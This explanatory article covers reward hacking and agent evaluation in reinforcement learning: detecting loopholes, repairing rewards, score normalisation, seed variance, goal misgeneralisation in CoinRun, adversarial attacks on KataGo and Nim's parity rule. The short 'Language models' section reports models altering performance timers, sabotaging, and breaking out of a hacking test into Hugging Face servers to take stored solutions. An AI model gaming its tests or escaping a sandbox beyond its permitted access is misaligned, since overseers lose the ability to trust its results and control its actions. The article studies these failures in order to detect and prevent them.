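The reward usually rises when an agent finds a loophole, so a graph of reward against training time can look like ordinary progress. A more reliable check is a second measure that training doesn't use, such as how often the boat finishes the race or which dungeon level the agent reaches. In Doom, the second measure was survival in the real game. If the reward rises and the second measure doesn't, the agent may be exploiting a loophole. The second measure has to stay out of the reward, or the agent could learn to exploit it too.

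Some rewards also have a known maximum. In the example with the shielded enemy, scaling would reduce a straightforward win from 360 points to 20, and each extra round of shooting at the shield would add about 2.8. Agents with a total of 25 must have damaged the same shield more than once.

Unusually long episodes can mean that the agent has found a repeatable source of reward and is putting off the end of the task. Unusually short ones can mean that the agent loses less reward by ending the task early than by attempting it. Suppose the agent gets −1 for every step, −10 for dying and +15 for reaching the exit. If the exit is 30 steps away, reaching it gives a total of −15, so an agent that dies at once does better.

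Recordings often show the loophole most clearly, because many exploits consist of a short cycle, such as circling the lagoon or baiting the enemy in Q\*bert. Repetition isn't proof, since good players also repeat themselves. The choice of episodes also matters. The Q\*bert network used the bug in only 8 of 30 test episodes, so three episodes picked at random would miss it about 39 percent of the time, while the highest-scoring episode would show it. Watching more episodes might not expose the fake grasp, because the recording itself was misleading. Detecting it requires a second camera or a sensor that registers whether the hand is touching the object.

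### Why a repair can leave another loophole

The most direct fix is to change the reward, but the designer then has to choose the right numbers. Suppose the StarCraft agents win 10 percent of battles on their own, and the built-in program wins 50 percent for them if they leave the area. With a reward of 1 for winning, leaving is worth 0.4 more on average than staying. A penalty of 0.3 for leaving wouldn't stop them. A penalty of 1 would, but the agents might then avoid the boundary even when retreating towards it would save a damaged unit. Changing what happens at the boundary avoided this problem because it removed the advantage of leaving without adding another reward to balance.

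Changing the environment usually fixes only the flaw people know about, and the change can introduce new flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe how, after the researchers added outer walls to stop the hide-and-seek agents from running away, the hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through a corner of those walls.

Another option is to reduce the reward for repetition. Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a game message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so the second appearance earned an eighth of the original reward. Even endless repetition would add only about 20 percent to the reward for the first appearance. Without this rule, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that its available actions didn't let it use. But the rule couldn't prevent the hallucination exploit, which had to work only once per episode. It also reduces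 the reward for useful repetition, such as fighting off several monsters of the same type.

Designers can also end an episode when an agent does something suspicious. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after the player lost a life, so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending each training episode at the first lost life would have made the baiting cycle worthless, but it would also have discouraged legitimate plans that sacrifice a life. Training programs for simulated walking robots usually end the episode when the robot's body drops too low. Dharna and colleagues report that one team removed this limit while looking for varied ways of walking, and its robot learned to glide along on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground. The limit had prevented this odd way of moving, which might be useful for a robot with damaged feet.

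Adding randomness, as in Doom, makes tricks that require precise control less reliable. Nobody has to identify the trick first, but too much randomness makes the task hard to learn. A world model can also keep training on the agent's own play in the real game. If the agent relies on fireballs vanishing, the new recordings will show fireballs hitting the agent, and the model can learn from them. The agent may still find other errors before the model has data to correct them.

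Human feedback can catch behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI thought a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling, which seems likely because circling is easy to see. But people can reward only what they can recognise, as the robot hand shows. Depth cues solved the problem with the hand, but they wouldn't reveal, for instance, that a grip was too weak to lift the object.

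If an exploit depends on a bug, it is usually best to fix the environment first, because that doesn't change what counts as good play. If the reward itself is wrong, a rule that takes back reward when progress is undone is safer than a penalty whose size someone has to guess. Either way, the designers need to retrain the agent and repeat the checks. They also need to repeat the checks whenever they improve the agent, because a more capable agent may find a loophole that earlier agents missed, as one did with the yellow mold in the Oracle task.

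### Language models

Language models also exploit their tests. When automatic tests decide whether a program is correct, a model can pass by solving the problem, by writing code that handles only the tested cases or by interfering with the tests. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* lists two examples from 2025. The evaluation organisation METR found OpenAI's model o3 altering the timers that measured its performance, and Anthropic reported that models that had learned to exploit their rewards in training also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the servers of the company Hugging Face, where they reached stored solutions to the test. They had used a lot of computing power to look for a way out instead of solving the problem they had been set. This happened during an evaluation, so the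 models had presumably picked up the tendency in earlier training. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, such a model can look for or read the scoring code, so it doesn't have to find a loophole by accident.

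## Judging what an agent has learned

A high score can mislead even when the agent has found no loophole. DQN scored 401 points in Breakout and 1,788 in Private Eye, but it played Breakout far better than people do and Private Eye far worse.

### Scores relative to a human tester

Percentages of human level, such as DQN's, are human-normalised scores:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

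With the figures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, DQN's result in Breakout is

$$\frac{401.2 - 1.7}{31.8 - 1.7} = \frac{399.5}{30.1} \approx 13.27$$

or 1,327 percent.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the tester's score and that of random play. In Video Pinball, the tester scored only 6 percent more than random play. DQN scored about two and a half times as much as the tester, but the formula divides by that small gap and gives 2,539 percent. In the second test, which started from positions in a human expert's games, the human score in Video Pinball was lower than the random one. The formula therefore gives Double DQN −2,670 percent, even though it scored seven times as much as random play. The published table omits the minus sign.

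A few games like this raise DQN's mean to 241 percent. The mean would be 219 percent without Breakout, and 136 percent without Breakout, Boxing and Video Pinball. Such games also distort comparisons between agents. Double DQN's mean was 89 percentage points higher than DQN's, and Video Pinball alone accounts for 54 of those points.

The interquartile mean avoids this. For DQN it leaves out the 12 best and 12 worst games, and the remaining 25 average 102 percent. But this figure would be the same if DQN had scored nothing in its 12 worst games. A performance profile keeps that information because, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains, it shows the whole distribution of scores instead of a single average. DQN exceeded a quarter of human level in 84 percent of the games, human level in 47 percent and twice human level in 29 percent.

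"Human level" is also a modest standard in some games. The tester scored 4,367 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record is 1.2 million.

### Luck between training runs

Training the same agent twice with the same settings can give quite different results, because the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the choice of training batches all depend on random numbers. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one agent ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms.

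Suppose two algorithms are in fact equally good, and the scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a researcher who compares the averages will often see a large gap anyway:

| Runs per algorithm | Chance of a gap of at least 20 percent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much median scores vary between small sets of runs for agents that learn Atari games from little play. They collected 100 runs per algorithm and repeatedly drew random sets of 5, 10 or 20, the numbers of runs used in the original publications. The median varied so much between sets that some published medians were far above or below what the algorithm typically achieves. There was still substantial uncertainty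 about the median with 50 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which varies less than the median, with a confidence interval, usually calculated by the bootstrap. With ten runs, the software draws ten scores at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages. They also prefer reporting the size of a difference to testing whether it is statistically significant, because a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no.

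*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows this advice closely. It reports interquartile means with 95 percent intervals from 2,000 resamples, though it also uses a significance test to decide which results to highlight. Each run's final score is its average over the last tenth of training. The Double DQN experiments instead evaluated the agent after every million steps and kept the best version, which can hide a later collapse in performance.

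Some researchers still report results from only one run. Gaspard's learning rule of 2026, for example, came from a single search. One run can show that a particular agent plays well, provided the agent plays many games, but it can't show that the same training would produce another agent as good.

### Starting somewhere else

The standard Atari test begins each game at its opening, after a short random wait. An agent might therefore do well by learning a routine that works only from there. In Wizard of Wor, a maze shooter, Double DQN scored 5,204 points from the usual start, slightly more than the human tester. From the human expert's positions it scored 155, while random play scored 804. Whatever it had learned was little use from those positions. (It held up better in most games, with a median of 88 percent of human level, compared with 115 percent from the usual start.)

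An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent tended to miss it and carry on to the end of the level.

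A shortage of training levels doesn't explain this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes training an agent of this kind on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward on every level, so the reward did not favour heading for the coin.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a loss of ability, but both can produce the same score. An agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that skilfully runs past the coin to the wall both get 0, so testers have to record separately whether the agent survived, how far it got and whether it took the coin. More practice at jumping won't help an agent that already jumps well. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, because the reward in CoinRun was right and the agent earned nothing by running to the wall.

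"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. An agent with a habit of moving right would act much the same as one that represented the end of the level as something to reach. Whether a goal is wrong also depends on what the designers intended. In one of the maze experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line, which is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

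Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less likely as they placed the coin randomly on more of the training levels. If the coin lies away from the end on one level in ten, an agent that heads for the end and always misses the coin on those levels earns an average reward of 9 instead of 10. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere.

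*CoinRun* reports another remedy, an algorithm called ACE. It let the agent keep learning, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved, and the agent learned to go for the coin. Both remedies require designers to suspect which two things the agent might confuse.

### Opponents that look for a weakness

Designers can train an opponent to search for an agent's faults instead of guessing what they are. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary played the same role as a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so KataGo couldn't learn to defend itself.

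The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which would imply an Elo rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. But it was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, a single rating for each player can't describe all three results. The adversary won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, the adversary surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring.

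Human experts could learn the method and use it to consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, which suggests that the weakness comes from something these programs share rather than a bug in KataGo.

Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including a different type of network and repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

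KataGo is still strong in ordinary games. Its usual opponents, including copies of itself, rarely play the positions in which it fails, so its results against them are little evidence of how well it plays those positions. A rating is a reliable guide to how an agent will do against opponents like those it has already played, but not against opponents who can study it.

Game companies have to plan for players who exploit weaknesses in trained agents. Sestini and colleagues expect players to score repeatedly once they find a weakness in a trained football goalkeeper. Their method can correct such a weakness in 2 to 4 hours of further training, but each correction increases the risk that the goalkeeper loses a skill it had already learned.

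### Nim and its rule

Nobody knows the best move in every Go position, so tests of Go programs can only sample their mistakes. Nim is simple enough to check completely. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning rule depends on parity, that is, on whether certain numbers are odd or even. Write each heap as a sum of different powers of two. For heaps of 1, 3 and 5, this gives:

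| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A player should leave every total even. Here all three are odd, and taking 3 counters from the heap of 5 makes them all even, leaving heaps of 1, 3 and 2, which contain two twos and two ones. The opponent can change only one heap, which always makes at least one total odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. The empty board has even totals too, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

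Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The network was poor at judging who was winning on the larger boards:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

On seven heaps, the network was also hardly better than chance at picking the best move. Yet its Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Someone who saw only the rating would have concluded that the program was learning Nim.

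Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in every position. One of their examples shows that a champion can be far from an expert. The game starts with a heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. If the first player takes the whole heap of 2, every remaining move removes a single counter, and the first player is certain to get the last one. An agent that has memorised this opening wins every time without counting anything. But if it meets the heap of 2 later in the game, with an unknown number of single counters left, it has to know whether that number is odd or even.

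Their five-heap program gave a probability of 97.9 percent to the winning first move, taking all 9 counters from the largest heap. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, the network gave 97.4 percent to taking 8. Search didn't correct this mistake. The published percentages imply that the program tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. It had presumably also misjudged the position after that move, since a good result would have led the search to try the move more often.

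Two further experiments tested whether the network was to blame. Replacing it with tables roughly doubled the accuracy of move choices on five heaps, although the tables were only about as accurate as the network at evaluating who was winning. The researchers also changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. The first result is good evidence that the network was an obstacle on the small board. The second is weaker evidence, because the changed game is much easier in every way.

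Parity is hard for a network to learn because partial information doesn't help. In Nim, if one heap is hidden, the other heaps don't show who is winning. A Go player who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess, and a network can start from such rough guesses and refine them. In Nim it has little to refine, and the results of early self-play games are often misleading too, because untrained players lose positions they should win.

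The experiments leave open whether self-play can learn Nim, and Zhou and Riis don't claim otherwise. They tested one main type of network, which reads the heaps in order although the order doesn't matter, with at most 100 simulations per move in training. If each of 500 rounds used 100 games, as their description suggests, the program played about 50,000 games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. The result also depends on what the agent observes. *NIM*, a demonstration page on Riis's later work, shows that a network that also sees the previous position can learn a local rule. If the totals were even before the opponent moved, the agent can tell from the opponent's change what it has to restore.

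Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same moves available in any position. Sprague and Grundy proved that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, so the difficulty may extend to other impartial games. But their theorem concerns who wins, not how easily a network can recognise the winner from the board, so each game needs its own test.

The result applies less to chess and Go, where players own their pieces and rough judgements are useful. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research show* (2026), a statement released when the journal *Machine Learning* published the paper, says that the result doesn't diminish what self-play has achieved in those games. But Zhou and Riis found related gaps in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In a chess position built to imitate Nim, its network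 gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning one 20.7 percent, though searching a few positions corrected the choice. In a position from a real game against Stockfish, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.
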